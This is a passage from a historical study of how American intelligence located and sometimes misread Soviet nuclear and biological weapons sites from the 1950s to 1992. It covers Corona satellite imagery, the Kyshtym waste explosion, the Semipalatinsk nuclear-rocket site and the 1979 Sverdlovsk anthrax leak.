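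Reeves's method could not have corrected the mistake. At the American rate, the entire diffusion plant would make 13 tonnes a year. A centrifuge plant with the same output would need about 50 megawatts if it used a twentieth of the power, or 100 if it used a tenth. His estimate for Sverdlovsk-44 had a margin of error of 150 megawatts either way, so he could have missed a second plant of the same capacity. If the Russians then switched off diffusion machines as centrifuges replaced them, the site's power use would fall while its output stayed the same or grew, and an analyst watching the power lines would conclude that production was declining.

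Power lines and aerial photographs did not reveal the change to centrifuges, but the Americans had other reasons to suspect it. Returning scientists had described the experiments at Sukhumi, and Gernot Zippe patented the design after he went home to the West. Nikolai Sinev, the chief Soviet centrifuge designer in the 1950s, later called this plagiarism. He wrote that the Soviet authorities decided not to protest because protesting would have revealed that they were working on the method themselves. As a result, Soviet engineers could not patent their own centrifuge abroad, and one of them was still complaining in the 1990s about the harm to morale and the economy.

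American officials also understood how useful the centrifuge could be. According to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, by late 1959 and early 1960 they were studying the danger that it would let more countries build the bomb. In March 1964, four months before the mistaken estimate, Levin, Powers and Von Halle (1964), in *Nth Power Evaluation*, assessed how likely various countries were to succeed with an open or secret centrifuge programme. They worked at Oak Ridge, so some of the best American enrichment experts were taking hidden centrifuge plants seriously while the intelligence agencies thought a Soviet one unlikely.

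The agencies were slow to change their minds. *Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023), another archive summary, covers an American assessment from September 1969, five years after the industrial plant was complete. The assessment mentions Soviet centrifuge experiments but treats even those as speculative.

In 1985 Albright and colleagues argued that satellites alone might not identify a secret centrifuge plant but that a wider intelligence effort probably would. They calculated that making five tonnes of weapons-grade uranium a year would take around 100,000 centrifuges, and thought that manufacturing and installing so many would reveal the plant. Looking for the factories is reasonable, because they leave more evidence than the finished plant does. But the Soviet Union had already built centrifuges on an industrial scale without American intelligence recognising it in the 1960s, and Sinev claimed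 that the secret lasted more than thirty years. Albright and colleagues still described the technology as "just coming into commercial use" more than two decades after the plant at Sverdlovsk-44 was finished.

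## Corona satellites and the search of the whole country, 1960 to 1972

A U-2 could photograph a secret plant well only if the CIA already knew roughly where it was. Corona, the first American reconnaissance satellite programme, largely removed the need for such leads. From August 1960 to May 1972, its cameras photographed the Soviet Union in strips wide enough for analysts to search for places nobody had reported.

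By January 1956 the US Air Force was planning reconnaissance satellites, including a version that would scan its film in orbit and send the pictures down by radio. A simpler method, returning the film itself to Earth, came first. *CORONA*, a short history by the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, traces this choice to two of Eisenhower's intelligence advisers, James Killian, the president of MIT, and Edwin Land, the inventor of the Polaroid camera. They preferred film return because they doubted that the technology of the day could transmit enough pictures or enough detail.

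Eisenhower approved the project in February 1958. The press had already linked the Air Force's satellites to spying, so he had the Air Force pretend to cancel the film-return version and secretly gave it to the CIA. Richard Bissell ran it there alongside the U-2 program.

### How Corona worked

The satellite circled the Earth about every 90 minutes in a low orbit that passed near the poles. Its camera swept from side to side across the satellite's path, photographing one narrow band of ground after another, and the exposed film wound into a capsule. At the end of the mission the capsule dropped away, fell through the atmosphere and opened a parachute, and an aircraft caught it in mid-air over the Pacific.

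The CIA counts 13 failures in a row at the start of the Corona programme, while the NRO counts 12, because the thirteenth spacecraft worked but carried no film. The fourteenth went up on 18 August 1960, and its capsule came back the next day with 3,000 feet (914 metres) of film. The pictures covered 4.3 million square kilometres, about a fifth of the Soviet Union. That is roughly five times the area of the U-2's best strips from all 23 completed deep flights, even on a generous estimate of their length.

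Each of Corona's strips was some 200 kilometres wide, compared with 8 for the U-2's best photographs. The Earth turned 22.5 degrees beneath the satellite during each orbit, so at the latitude of Sverdlovsk each strip was nearly 1,400 kilometres west of the last. Filling the gaps between strips took about seven days of well-spaced passes, but the first successful mission lasted only one day. Corona flew 145 missions, about one a month on average, so analysts might have to wait weeks for a second look at a site.

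The early pictures were also much less sharp than the U-2's. The first camera had a resolution of 12 metres, so it could not show anything much smaller than that. Later cameras improved this to 3 metres, and the last model reached between 1.5 and 2. The 38-metre-long reactor hall at Tomsk-7 would have been little more than a smudge in 1960. By the end of the programme, interpreters could have made out its general shape and seen whether it had been extended.

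A metre of film from the first mission covered about 4,700 square kilometres. The whole of Arzamas-16, with its forests and double fences, would have filled the equivalent of five centimetres. Interpreters no longer needed to know a site's location in advance, but because each site took up so little film, they still needed some idea of what to look for, such as a fence line through a forest, a railway spur or a power line with no town at the end of it.

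### Counting missiles

Missile launchers suited this kind of search because they were large, in the open and close to railways. U-2 pilots had followed too few railway lines to prove much, but as satellites covered more of the network, the failure to find launchers became real evidence that they were not there.

In a chapter of Haines and Leggett's *Watching the Bear*, the former ambassador Raymond Garthoff compares the American forecasts with what the Soviet Union built.

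| Date and source of forecast | Intercontinental missiles forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957, CIA | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| August 1960, CIA | Up to 700 by mid-1963 | 209 at most |
| June 1961, CIA | Up to 400 by mid-1964 | 209 |
| June 1961, Air Force | Up to 1,450 by mid-1966 | Not reached until 1971 |

In 1961 the agencies disagreed about how many Soviet missiles were already in service. Their figures for the middle of that year ran from "a few" to 125, and the official estimate was 50 to 100. Officials thought this estimate "probably too high" before they formally changed it, according to an intelligence paper that the State Department later published.

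In September the agencies cut the estimate to between 10 and 25, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website. The website gives the previous figure as 140 to 200, which does not match the June estimate and probably comes from an older forecast. Even the new estimate was at least two and a half times the actual number, but it ended the fear of a missile gap.

Satellite photographs were the main reason for the change, but analysts had other evidence. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, had supplied missile intelligence, and the military writer Gresham notes that some of it went into the September estimate. Analysts also reconsidered a long pause in Soviet tests of the country's big missile in 1958 and 1959. The Air Force had thought the pause meant that the missile worked and was going into service, while the CIA, the Army and the Navy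 had suspected unsolved problems. By 1961 it was clear that there had been problems, and that Soviet leaders had decided to wait for a better missile.

Even without satellite photographs, the Army and the Navy had consistently given the lowest estimates, which were closest to the truth. The photographs mattered because they settled a dispute that the agencies could not resolve by reasoning about Soviet intentions.

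### Searching the Urals

Nuclear plants were harder to assess than missile sites because they did not all look alike. In the National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* (1961), interpreters tried to find out where the region's electricity was going. They were asked about two power lines supposedly under construction from the town of Asbest, perhaps to Sverdlovsk-44. They were also asked to search the area between Sverdlovsk and Verkhniy Ufaley, a town to the south, for new industry that might explain why the area had so much power.

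The interpreters compared satellite photographs with earlier ones from the U-2 and drew on Soviet publications and intelligence reports. They estimated that the Urals had about 6,500 megawatts of generating capacity, with another 3,500 to 4,000 planned or under construction. Charles Reeves's 1959 estimates of power use at the three atomic sites in the Urals total about 1,250 megawatts, roughly a fifth of the existing capacity. Ordinary industry could have used the rest, but another large plant could also have gone unnoticed in a region with so much power.

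Cloud, haze and drifting snow covered much of the satellite film. The interpreters could see nothing between Sverdlovsk-45 and Sverdlovsk-44, and could see the ground between Sverdlovsk and Chelyabinsk only through a few gaps. Asbest was under cloud, and so was Chelyabinsk-40, which the U-2 had also failed to photograph clearly. Satellite photographs had contributed to only a handful of the 39 power plant entries in the report's main list.

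Two cleared strips, probably for 110-kilovolt power lines, ran into a cloud-covered area near Arti, south-west of Sverdlovsk. The interpreters traced one back to a substation at Mikhaylovskiy and the other to one at Nyazepetrovsk. The ground around the cloud was visible, and they saw no other power line coming out, so something under the cloud was probably using the electricity. Maps showed no industry there that would need such a supply. A few reports mentioned a possible chemical plant, but the interpreters thought the power might be for something else.

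At Bagaryak, the interpreters could just make out a possible substation, a large structure and many tracks leading to a small community through a hole in the cloud. Some reports indicated that graphite came from the area, which would have interested anyone studying Soviet reactors. The interpreters listed Arti, Bagaryak and the area around Chelyabinsk-40 for further study. Satellite photographs were now providing leads, which later photographs would have to follow up.

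The search for new industry was "fruitless", at least in the cloud-free areas. Chelyabinsk-70, the second Soviet warhead design centre, had existed since 1957 only about 30 kilometres east of Verkhniy Ufaley. Interpreters looking for a large user of electricity might well have passed over it even in clear weather, because a design laboratory uses little power.

In August the National Photographic Interpretation Center issued a correction to its map of the power network. One line, marked as 400 or 500 kilovolts, should have read "planned 220 KV". The power a line can carry rises roughly with the square of its voltage, so the mistake would have exaggerated this line's capacity three- to fivefold. The line had only been planned, which shows that the map relied on Soviet publications as well as photographs.

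Cloud was less of an obstacle to satellites than to the U-2 because satellites kept returning. If the sky over a site is clear one day in three, a single flight will fail two times out of three, but six attempts on unrelated days will all fail only about one time in eleven. Eisenhower would never have allowed six U-2 flights to one cloudy target.

### The plant inside the mountain

Krasnoyarsk-26 shows how much analysts could learn about a plant whose most important part was underground. Lowenhaupt traces the first clue to the defector Icarus, the former security police colonel. Early in 1951 Icarus reported that Wismut, the Soviet uranium company in East Germany, had sent many trainloads of mining equipment to Krasnoyarsk the year before. He concluded that the Russians were opening a uranium mine, but they needed the equipment to dig out space for reactors.

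The Soviet security police then gave away the location in the list of administrative centres they published each year. By 1952 the list no longer included any centres in an area near Krasnoyarsk, north of the Trans-Siberian Railway and south of where the Kan river joins the Yenisei. Anyone who compared it with an older list could outline the secret area on a map.

A German prisoner of war who had worked there in construction for several years had heard of many kilometres of concrete-lined tunnels. This was hearsay, but so much concrete suggested something more permanent than an ordinary mine. Then, in early 1957, the balloon photographs from the Aleutians showed a new city with apartment houses, laboratories, warehouses and machine shops, next to what looked like a vast mining operation.

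According to Burr, another informant who was at the site in mid-1957 counted eight watchtowers and described an "entirely underground" plant where workers sweated heavily and went to a free buffet for milk. He also described "tremendous heat" rising from the elevator shaft all day. The heat probably came from something other than a reactor, because Burr dates the first plutonium production to 1958. The guards could not have explained it, because Regulation No. 303 made it an offence for them to be too curious about the plant.

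A U-2 sent to photograph Krasnoyarsk-26 in August 1957 found the site under cloud. About four years later, the American agencies still had doubts about it. *The Soviet Nuclear Program* lists only Chelyabinsk-40 and Tomsk-7 as identified plutonium sites and describes the evidence for any others as insufficient. Krasnoyarsk-26 had by then been making plutonium for about three years.

It is not clear which evidence convinced them. Satellite photographs probably played a large part, because in January 1965 interpreters were giving CIA's nuclear analysts enlarged pictures of the site (*Photographic Enlargements of the Dodonovo Atomic Energy Complex, USSR*, CIA, 1965). Four months later a National Intelligence Estimate correctly listed Krasnoyarsk-26 among the plutonium centres.

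The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Dodonovo Atomic Energy Complex* (1970) shows how much detail interpreters could eventually see. It describes the town and its industry, which occupied a corridor about 16 kilometres long and 2 kilometres wide along the Yenisei. The table lists what an analyst could reasonably infer from the main features.

| Visible feature | Reasonable inference | What it left open |
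|---|---|---|
| Steam pipes to the tunnel entrances, including one for a railway | A large plant was operating inside the mountain | What the plant made |
| Second heating plant, built in 1962–63 at the same time as a steam plant in the operating area | The underground works were still growing | What the Russians had added |
| Two 35-kilovolt power lines to the underground area | Probably not a gaseous diffusion plant, unless other lines carried far more power | The total electricity supply |
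| Demolished labour camp | Prisoners had done much of the building and had left | When each reactor started |
| Extensive new housing | A large, permanent workforce | How many people worked underground |

The electricity supply was a useful clue because Sverdlovsk-44, a diffusion plant, had needed ten lines of 110 and 220 kilovolts. A plant with a huge excavation, plenty of river water and a modest power supply was more likely to contain reactors than diffusion machines. Analysts had been able to count the reactors at Tomsk-7 from the air, but those at Krasnoyarsk-26 were all inside the mountain, so photographs could not show how many there were or how powerful they were. IPPNW (2023), the international physicians' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, puts the number at three.

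The cooling water was not much help either. The Yenisei carries about 3,000 cubic metres of water past the site every second. A reactor producing 2,000 megawatts of heat, the power later assumed for those at Tomsk-7, would warm the river by only about 0.16 °C once the water had mixed. The water was much warmer where it left the plant, and a patch of open water in winter might have shown up in photographs. But the patch's size would also have depended on the weather and the current, so it would have been a poor guide to the reactors' power.

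Interpreters could not determine the function of two fenced industrial sections above ground in the northern part of the town. The buildings resembled ones for general machine building, assembly and storage. The interpreters found no clues in the goods in the crane yards, in the open railway wagons, or in the round-roofed rail cars, about 21 metres long and similar to passenger cars, that they often saw in one section. From years of photographs, they learned the buildings' dimensions and roughly when builders had finished them.

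### The 1965 inventory

By about 1961, the agencies had identified two plutonium sites and two gaseous diffusion plants, and thought there was probably a third diffusion plant near Lake Baikal. By the National Intelligence Estimate of May 1965, Bukharin writes, they had correctly identified every centre that made plutonium or enriched uranium. They had also found the design centre at Arzamas-16, the warhead assembly plants at Sverdlovsk-45 and Zlatoust-36, and some of the uranium processing plants. They knew about Penza-19 too, which Bukharin calls a component factory in his text and an assembly plant in his table.

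That makes nine of the ten closed nuclear cities. Bukharin's list omits Chelyabinsk-70, but the list may be incomplete, and the CIA did have a name for the site at some point. If the agencies had not yet identified it, its weak signature would explain why.

Before Corona, returnees, intercepted letters and U-2 photographs had already revealed most of the older sites in this inventory. Corona probably contributed most at Krasnoyarsk-26 and at Krasnoyarsk-45, the newest enrichment plant, which the agencies had not listed as operating in about 1961.

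The CIA seems to have missed the institutes and factories in Moscow, Sverdlovsk, Novosibirsk and Gorky (now Nizhny Novgorod) that worked on the non-nuclear parts of warheads. Bukharin doubts that the agency knew of them, and such places would have been hard to find. His doubt is hard to confirm, though, because the CIA could have known about a factory without mentioning it in an estimate, and declassified estimates often have passages missing.

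A factory making electrical or mechanical parts for warheads uses no more power or water than one making parts for radios or tractors. It does not need a new town, because its workers can live in an existing city. It needs guards and a wall, but many Soviet factories had both. An interpreter studying satellite photographs of Novosibirsk would have seen dozens of similar industrial buildings and had no reason to pick out one of them, even if the photographs had been sharper.

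To find these places, the West needed documents from inside or people who had worked there, and Soviet security was strongest at preventing such leaks. By the late 1960s the KGB had about 166,000 informers watching Soviet society. It had special units to protect the nuclear programme and helped each plant invent a cover story. In its annual report for 1967, the KGB recorded the arrest of Malyshev, a technician at an important nuclear ministry installation who had contacted foreigners to pass them secrets. Penkovsky had supplied information on nuclear matters as well as missiles, but KGB officers exposed him after following British and Canadian diplomats in 1961.

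### Soviet measures against satellites

The Soviet government knew that satellites were photographing its nuclear sites and tried to hide what it could. In the same 1967 report, the KGB mentioned "significant work" on camouflaging nuclear weapons depots and other sites from space reconnaissance. At one nuclear test site, crews worked on the devices under a tent so that satellites couldn't see them.

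The camouflage of the depots is much harder to judge. The KGB was describing its own achievements to the Soviet leadership, and its claim of "significant work" does not show that the camouflage succeeded. In at least one case it came too late to hide the construction. A U-2 photographed the puzzling facility at Mozhaysk in 1956, while it was still being built, and by 1961, Burr notes, CIA photo-interpreters had concluded that it was for storing nuclear weapons.

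Other precautions protected information that satellites could not photograph. Most communications between the nuclear plants and Moscow went by landline or microwave, which were much harder for American listening stations to intercept than short-wave radio. Couriers carried the most sensitive papers, including production figures for the warhead assembly plants. So even with excellent photographs of an assembly plant, analysts had little chance of finding out how many warheads it made.

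None of these measures could hide a plutonium or enrichment complex. A tent could cover a bomb, but there was no practical way to conceal a 400-megawatt power station, a railway and a town of tens of thousands of people. At Krasnoyarsk-26, the mountain hid the reactors but not the rest of the site, partly because such a large excavation required trainloads of equipment, a labour camp and a new city.

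Bukharin concludes that the Soviet Union failed to hide its large nuclear plants from above but was very effective at concealing what happened in them. A Corona satellite photographed the enrichment plant at Krasnoyarsk-45 in May 1970, but an aerial view could not show which machines were under the roof. American intelligence had already missed the change to centrifuges at Sverdlovsk-44 for this reason. Biological weapons plants presented a similar difficulty because they could pass for ordinary factories.

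In 1973, a year after the last Corona mission, the Soviet government set up a State Technical Commission to develop defences against every kind of technical espionage, evidently judging that the tents, landlines and camouflaged depots had not been enough.

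## Sites seen but misunderstood: an explosion, a test site and biological weapons, 1957 to 1992

By the mid-1960s American intelligence had located nearly all the large Soviet nuclear plants, but analysts still misjudged what happened at some known sites. American officials were still rejecting the true cause of the 1957 explosion at Chelyabinsk-40 twenty years later. In the 1970s the head of US Air Force intelligence mistook a test site for nuclear rockets for a beam-weapon laboratory. The most serious misjudgements concerned biological weapons, which were made in plants that could pass for drug or vaccine factories.

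### The explosion at Chelyabinsk-40

Extracting plutonium leaves a highly radioactive liquid that gives off heat for years. From 1953 the operators at Chelyabinsk-40 stored it in 300-cubic-metre steel tanks in a buried concrete trench, cooled by water flowing around them. Cochran and Norris pieced together from Russian accounts how the cooling failed. Some instruments broke, and the radiation was too strong for anyone to repair them. As the liquid evaporated, the tanks rose and broke the seals on their pipes, and waste leaked into the cooling water. The plant could not clean that much water, so the operators cooled the tanks only from time to time. Then the cooling failed completely in a tank that nobody was monitoring.

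The waste dried out, leaving nitrates and acetates that heated to about 350 °C. At 16:20 on 29 September 1957 they exploded with the force of 5 to 10 tons of TNT, although another estimate is ten times higher. The explosion threw a metre-thick concrete lid 25 metres and released about 20 million curies of radioactivity. Nine-tenths of this landed close to the tank, and the wind spread the rest over a strip about 300 kilometres long. The authorities took seven to ten days to evacuate the three worst-hit villages, where 1,054 people lived. They began moving people from other places about eight months after the explosion. In all, about 10,700 people had to leave 23 villages.

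The CIA started to hear about the accident in May 1958. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* includes several of the CIA's reports. The table compares them with what Russian officials later disclosed.

| CIA report | What the informants said | What Russian officials later disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| May 1958 | An accidental atomic explosion in Chelyabinsk province that spring had killed several score people | The explosion was chemical and happened the previous September |
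| March 1959 | After an accident in the winter of 1957, food shops in the town of Kamensk-Uralskiy closed, and people queued for fresh supplies sold from trucks | The radioactive cloud reached the area about four hours after the explosion |
| August 1959 | The authorities had resettled people from several places because the soil was contaminated | The authorities evacuated 23 villages |
| February 1961 | An explosion in March 1958 had wrecked part of a nuclear plant near Kyshtym, and the authorities had burned down contaminated villages | The second round of evacuations began around the end of May 1958 |

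The informants got the date wrong and did not know the cause, but they described the effects well. The 1961 informant had worked for a construction institute in the Urals. He had seen signs by the Techa river forbidding people to drink from it, and he reported that health inspectors checked the peasants' food at the entrance to the Chelyabinsk market. He said he could not tell whether the explosion had been nuclear or chemical. Other reports were harder to believe. One from December 1961 described red dust that made leaves curl up and fall, and a hospital full of people whose skin was peeling off.

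The CIA kept all this secret. The public first heard of the accident in the autumn of 1976 from Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biochemist living in England. He wrote that buried nuclear waste had overheated and erupted "like a violent volcano", killing hundreds of people. He was right about the waste, but he placed it near Blagoveshchensk, about 300 kilometres south-west of the actual site. The CIA's imagery analysts searched that area for a waste burial ground, found none and closed the project on 27 December 1976, although an informant had named Kyshtym fifteen years earlier.

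In November 1977 the CIA released redacted versions of eleven of its reports to an energy campaigner who had requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, and withheld fifteen other documents. The reports did not persuade American nuclear officials that Medvedev was right. Dale Myers, the Under Secretary of Energy, told a congressional committee chairman in January 1978 that his department had been "unable to conceive of" a credible accident in which waste exploded. In the CIA's *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), a memo to the agency's director, officials called such an explosion "a scientifically incredible event".

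They were probably judging Soviet waste by their own. Myers assumed that Soviet waste management had been "generally similar to ours". But the Soviet extraction process left up to 100 grams of sodium nitrate and 80 grams of sodium acetate in each litre of waste. Once the water had evaporated, the nitrate could supply the oxygen to burn the acetate.

In the 1980s, some experts still did not accept that a waste explosion had occurred. Soran and Stillman (1982), in *Analysis of the alleged Kyshtym disaster*, accepted that there was a contaminated area east of Kyshtym but blamed general Soviet carelessness. Their mistake is understandable, because the plant had also contaminated its surroundings by dumping waste in the Techa and in Lake Karachay. In 1967, after a dry winter and a hot summer, the wind blew radioactive dust from the lake's exposed bed over at least 1,800 square kilometres, including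 some of the land contaminated in 1957.

Satellites photographed the damage in the 1960s and early 1970s. Kiarszys (2021), in *A Nuclear Generator of Clouds*, studied declassified pictures from Corona and GAMBIT, a later satellite with a much sharper camera. He found abandoned villages, dying forests, diverted rivers and hundreds of square kilometres of uninhabited wasteland. This supports the stories of Soviet fugitives, which many people in the West had dismissed as exaggerated. The photographs are much better evidence for the scale of the damage than for its cause, since a village abandoned because of the river would look the same from space as one abandoned because of the explosion.

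*The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957 and the Politics of the Cold War* (Rabl 2012) argues that by 1960 informants and aerial photographs had given the CIA a clear picture of the accident, and that the agency kept quiet to protect the American nuclear industry. The first claim is hard to accept, because the CIA apparently had no clear photograph of the site in 1960 and its officials still did not believe in the true cause in 1978. There is some evidence for the second claim. A 1978 CIA memo advised against publishing an account of the accident because Americans were arguing fiercely about nuclear safety and the agency might get caught between the two sides. But CIA officials also seem to have sincerely believed that the story of a waste explosion was false.

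Moscow acknowledged the explosion in June 1989. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*, the official news agency said there had been no casualties. That may be true of the explosion itself, but it leaves out any later illness among people who had eaten contaminated food for months before they were moved.

### A rocket site taken for a beam weapon

Analysts had known what Chelyabinsk-40 was for, but they could not agree on the purpose of an isolated installation at the southern edge of the Semipalatinsk nuclear test site. The CIA called it URDF-3, short for "unidentified research and development facility". Major General George Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence, believed the Russians were developing a charged-particle beam there. Such a weapon would destroy incoming missile warheads with a stream of protons or other particles travelling at close to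 the speed of light.

Keegan retired in January 1977 and took his case to the public. In May, Robinson (1977) set out the evidence in *Article on Soviet Beam Weapons*, published in the trade journal *Aviation Week*. Pike (1992), in *The Death-Beam Gap*, later matched each part of that evidence to the installation's real purpose, testing reactors for nuclear rockets.

| What analysts observed | Keegan's interpretation | Real purpose |
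|---|---|---|
| A building about 61 by 213 metres, reportedly with walls 3 metres thick | It held a particle accelerator and its power supply | It served three test reactors |
| Steel spheres about 18 metres across, in chambers cut into granite | They captured the energy of nuclear explosions to power the beam | They were tanks for liquid hydrogen |
| Railway tank cars full of liquid hydrogen | The hydrogen was for the tubes that carried the beam | It was rocket propellant |
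| Five rings of sensors around the building, with a sensor every 5 degrees | They tracked the beam | They measured radiation from open-air tests |
| Large hydrogen flames and traces of tritium in the upper atmosphere | The Russians were releasing gas from beam tests | The flames were rocket exhaust |

In a nuclear rocket, a reactor heats hydrogen, which rushes out of a nozzle and pushes the rocket forward. Testing such an engine on the ground requires a lot of liquid hydrogen, somewhere to store it and a way to check for escaping radiation.

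The CIA and its Nuclear Intelligence Board rejected Keegan's conclusion. They and some physicists proposed about twenty other explanations, including a test site for supersonic ramjets and one for commercial reactors. The reactor theory came closest to the truth. Its supporters had noticed that the layout resembled some known Soviet reactors, but the Air Force believed it had disproved all the alternative theories.

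The Air Force also asked a panel of its scientific advisers to examine the evidence. They met for three days at the Livermore weapons laboratory and rejected nearly all of it, mainly because they saw no way to control such a beam. Some of them had worked on Seesaw, an American beam project that the Defense Department had abandoned, and Keegan's supporters complained that these physicists thought the Russians could not succeed where they had failed. Keegan recruited young physicists to answer the panel. Within a few months they decided that all the panel's objections could be overcome, and that Soviet scientists had already done so.

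Part of Keegan's case must have seemed convincing because his team had correctly predicted that the Russians would release hydrogen and that early-warning satellites would detect it. But a rocket engine would release hydrogen too, so the prediction could not show which explanation was right. The analysts who first looked at the sensor rings had correctly guessed that they were for monitoring clouds of gas, but others later decided that the rings were too precise for that.

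Daniel Graham, a former director of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), objected that Keegan had built his case on too many worst-case assumptions. Robinson reported that a beam weapon needed progress in seven areas of high-energy physics. Even if the Russians had an 80 per cent chance of success in each, and the chances were independent, their chance of succeeding in all seven would be only 21 per cent.

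President Carter, his defence secretary and the CIA all publicly denied that the Soviets had made a breakthrough. Keegan still had some influence on policy. Pike credits the uproar with helping to expand American research on beam weapons and lasers, which later formed the basis of President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative.

Nobody seems to have suggested a nuclear rocket at the time. The United States had ended its nuclear rocket programme before the Russians began testing theirs, and the Russians had not announced one. The Russians also tried to run their tests when no American imaging satellite was overhead. In October 1991 the CIA (1991) reported that Soviet scientists had been developing rocket reactors for more than thirty years, and American visitors toured the installation in September 1992. They learned that the steel of the buried spheres was fairly thin, because concrete and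 the surrounding granite supported it. Keegan's team had thought the steel was extremely thick, and had found out how the Russians could have welded it.

Pike calls Keegan's mistake one of the major intelligence failures of the Cold War. That is a little harsh on American intelligence as a whole, since the CIA and most of the experts consulted had rejected the idea of a beam weapon, though they still failed to work out what the site was. The idea of directed-energy research at Semipalatinsk also had some truth to it, because Soviet scientists had used one of the reactors there to test ideas for lasers. Some young Russian scientists who had read about "Keegan's beam" in the Western press were thrilled to be posted to Semipalatinsk, then disappointed to find that the beam did not exist.

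### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg) appeared on maps, unlike the closed cities named after it, but it was off limits to most foreigners. American intelligence had long suspected that Compound 19, a military microbiology centre there, was developing biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union had signed, banned such weapons but allowed countries to keep small amounts of dangerous microbes for vaccines and other protective work.

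In April and May 1979 an anthrax epidemic killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk. A Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt published the first Western report that October. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) collects the American documents on the case. In the earliest, dated 15 October 1979, the CIA passed on an émigré's account of 40 to 60 deaths and treated a weapons accident as one possible explanation.

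After more detailed stories appeared in early 1980, American analysts re-examined satellite photographs and intercepted communications from the previous spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by Dmitri Ustinov, the defence minister. The evidence had been available for most of a year, but nobody had understood it until the émigrés explained what to look for.

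The agencies gave their judgement in March 1980. The State Department's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* attributes the epidemic to an accident at the military facility and finds a "high probability" that the Soviet Union still had an active biological weapons programme there. The State Department agreed that the accident had involved weapons stocks but saw too little evidence of current production. Nineteen months later, a working group of the same intelligence committee judged an active programme at the site only "possible", much closer to the State Department's position.

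Soviet officials insisted that the victims had eaten contaminated meat. This was plausible, because anthrax occurred naturally in the region and vets had reported cases in animals before doctors reported any in people. Autopsies could have settled the matter, since anthrax from meat usually attacks the gut, while inhaled anthrax attacks the chest. But the Soviet government controlled the autopsy records and did not let foreign investigators into the city.

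American analysts thought both inhalational and intestinal anthrax were involved. The deaths had continued for nearly two months, and the analysts believed inhaled spores would kill much sooner. They therefore supposed that the first victims had breathed in spores from Compound 19 and that later victims had eaten meat from cattle infected by the same cloud.

The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to review the evidence. He noticed no sign of intestinal anthrax, which made him doubt the sources, mostly second-hand accounts from Soviet doctors. An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk at the time also told Meselson that he had seen nothing unusual. Meselson had found a weakness in the American theory, but an absence of intestinal cases would have been an even bigger problem for the Soviet explanation, which blamed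 meat alone.

In April 1988 Soviet scientists brought autopsy data to meetings in the United States, and Meselson called the meat explanation "completely plausible". The following year he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. The CIA was unconvinced. The Russians had suggested that so many victims were men because the head of the household got the biggest portion of meat, and because heavy drinking had given many men ulcers or gastritis, which made them more vulnerable.

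The American government caused some of the scepticism about its case. Since the early 1980s it had also accused Soviet allies of spraying a fungal poison, "yellow rain", in Southeast Asia, a charge investigators eventually found unsubstantiated. The estimates for Sverdlovsk did not inspire much confidence either.

| Source of estimate | Deaths | Anthrax spores released |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, October 1979 | 40 to 60 | No figure |
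| Émigré newspaper, early 1980 | About 1,000 | A large amount |
| US Air Force, autumn 1980 | 200 to 2,000 | No figure |
| US Army, October 1981 | No figure | Tens of kilograms |
| DIA, 1986 | No figure | Up to 10 kilograms |
| Meselson's team, 1994 | 68 | A few milligrams to a gram |

The CIA's first report came closest on the number of deaths. The American government used the size of the release as legal evidence, arguing that such a large quantity could not have been for vaccines or defence. Analysts estimated the release from the number of victims and the dose they thought would infect a person, so an exaggerated death toll also exaggerated the release. But the death toll explains only a small part of the disagreement, because reducing the deaths from 1,000 to 68 would make the release about 15 times smaller, while the DIA's upper estimate of the release is 10,000 times Meselson's. William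 Patrick, who had spent more than thirty years in biological weapons research at Fort Detrick, recalled that he and other experts "hooted" at Meselson's estimate.

Even if Meselson was right about how much escaped, a large factory can have a small leak. The laboratory might have been doing defensive research, as he thought, but the size of the release was weak evidence for that.

### The map that settled the cause

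Political change in Russia made an investigation possible. Boris Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region during the epidemic, and he believed that the military and the KGB had lied to him about it. As Russian president in February 1992, he told President Bush that the American accusations were true. That June, Meselson led a team to Sverdlovsk, and he went back in August 1993.

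Autopsy slides showed the chest damage typical of inhaled anthrax. The researchers also interviewed families, compared lists of the dead and marked where each victim had lived and worked. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (Meselson and colleagues, 1994) found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died farther south along the same line. The zone was parallel to a northerly wind that blew shortly before the outbreak.

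Contaminated meat would have made people ill wherever traders sold it, and those places had no reason to line up with the wind. The researchers also concluded that people and animals had been exposed at nearly the same time, so the earlier reports of sick animals no longer supported the meat explanation. Inhaled anthrax alone could explain the two months of deaths, because research from the 1950s had shown that symptoms could take weeks to appear.

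American intelligence had been right about the accident for more than a decade, although it was wrong about the meat. In March 1980 the DIA reported that many of the victims worked at a ceramics factory next to the military installation, but analysts could not map the other victims without their names, addresses and workplaces. The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* gives the death toll as 68 and attributes the findings to two years of interviews and unique access to Russian health records.

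The exact cause of the leak is less certain. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of the Soviet programme, had heard that workers on one shift removed a clogged air filter and left a note asking the next shift to replace it. According to Dawn, the note went missing or nobody acted on it for several hours. This account is second-hand, but it is more plausible than the explosion described in the first newspaper reports.

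### Biopreparat's civilian cover

Analysts had a reason to watch Compound 19 because it was a military site. But from the mid-1970s the Soviet Union ran much of its biological weapons research through Biopreparat, a huge, supposedly civilian organisation. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes how Soviet leaders protected this cover story. According to an American memo of September 1992, based on conversations with people who had worked in the programme, Moscow transferred research to existing civilian institutes and created new ones. Some of these institutes were using genetic engineering to make microbes more suitable as weapons.

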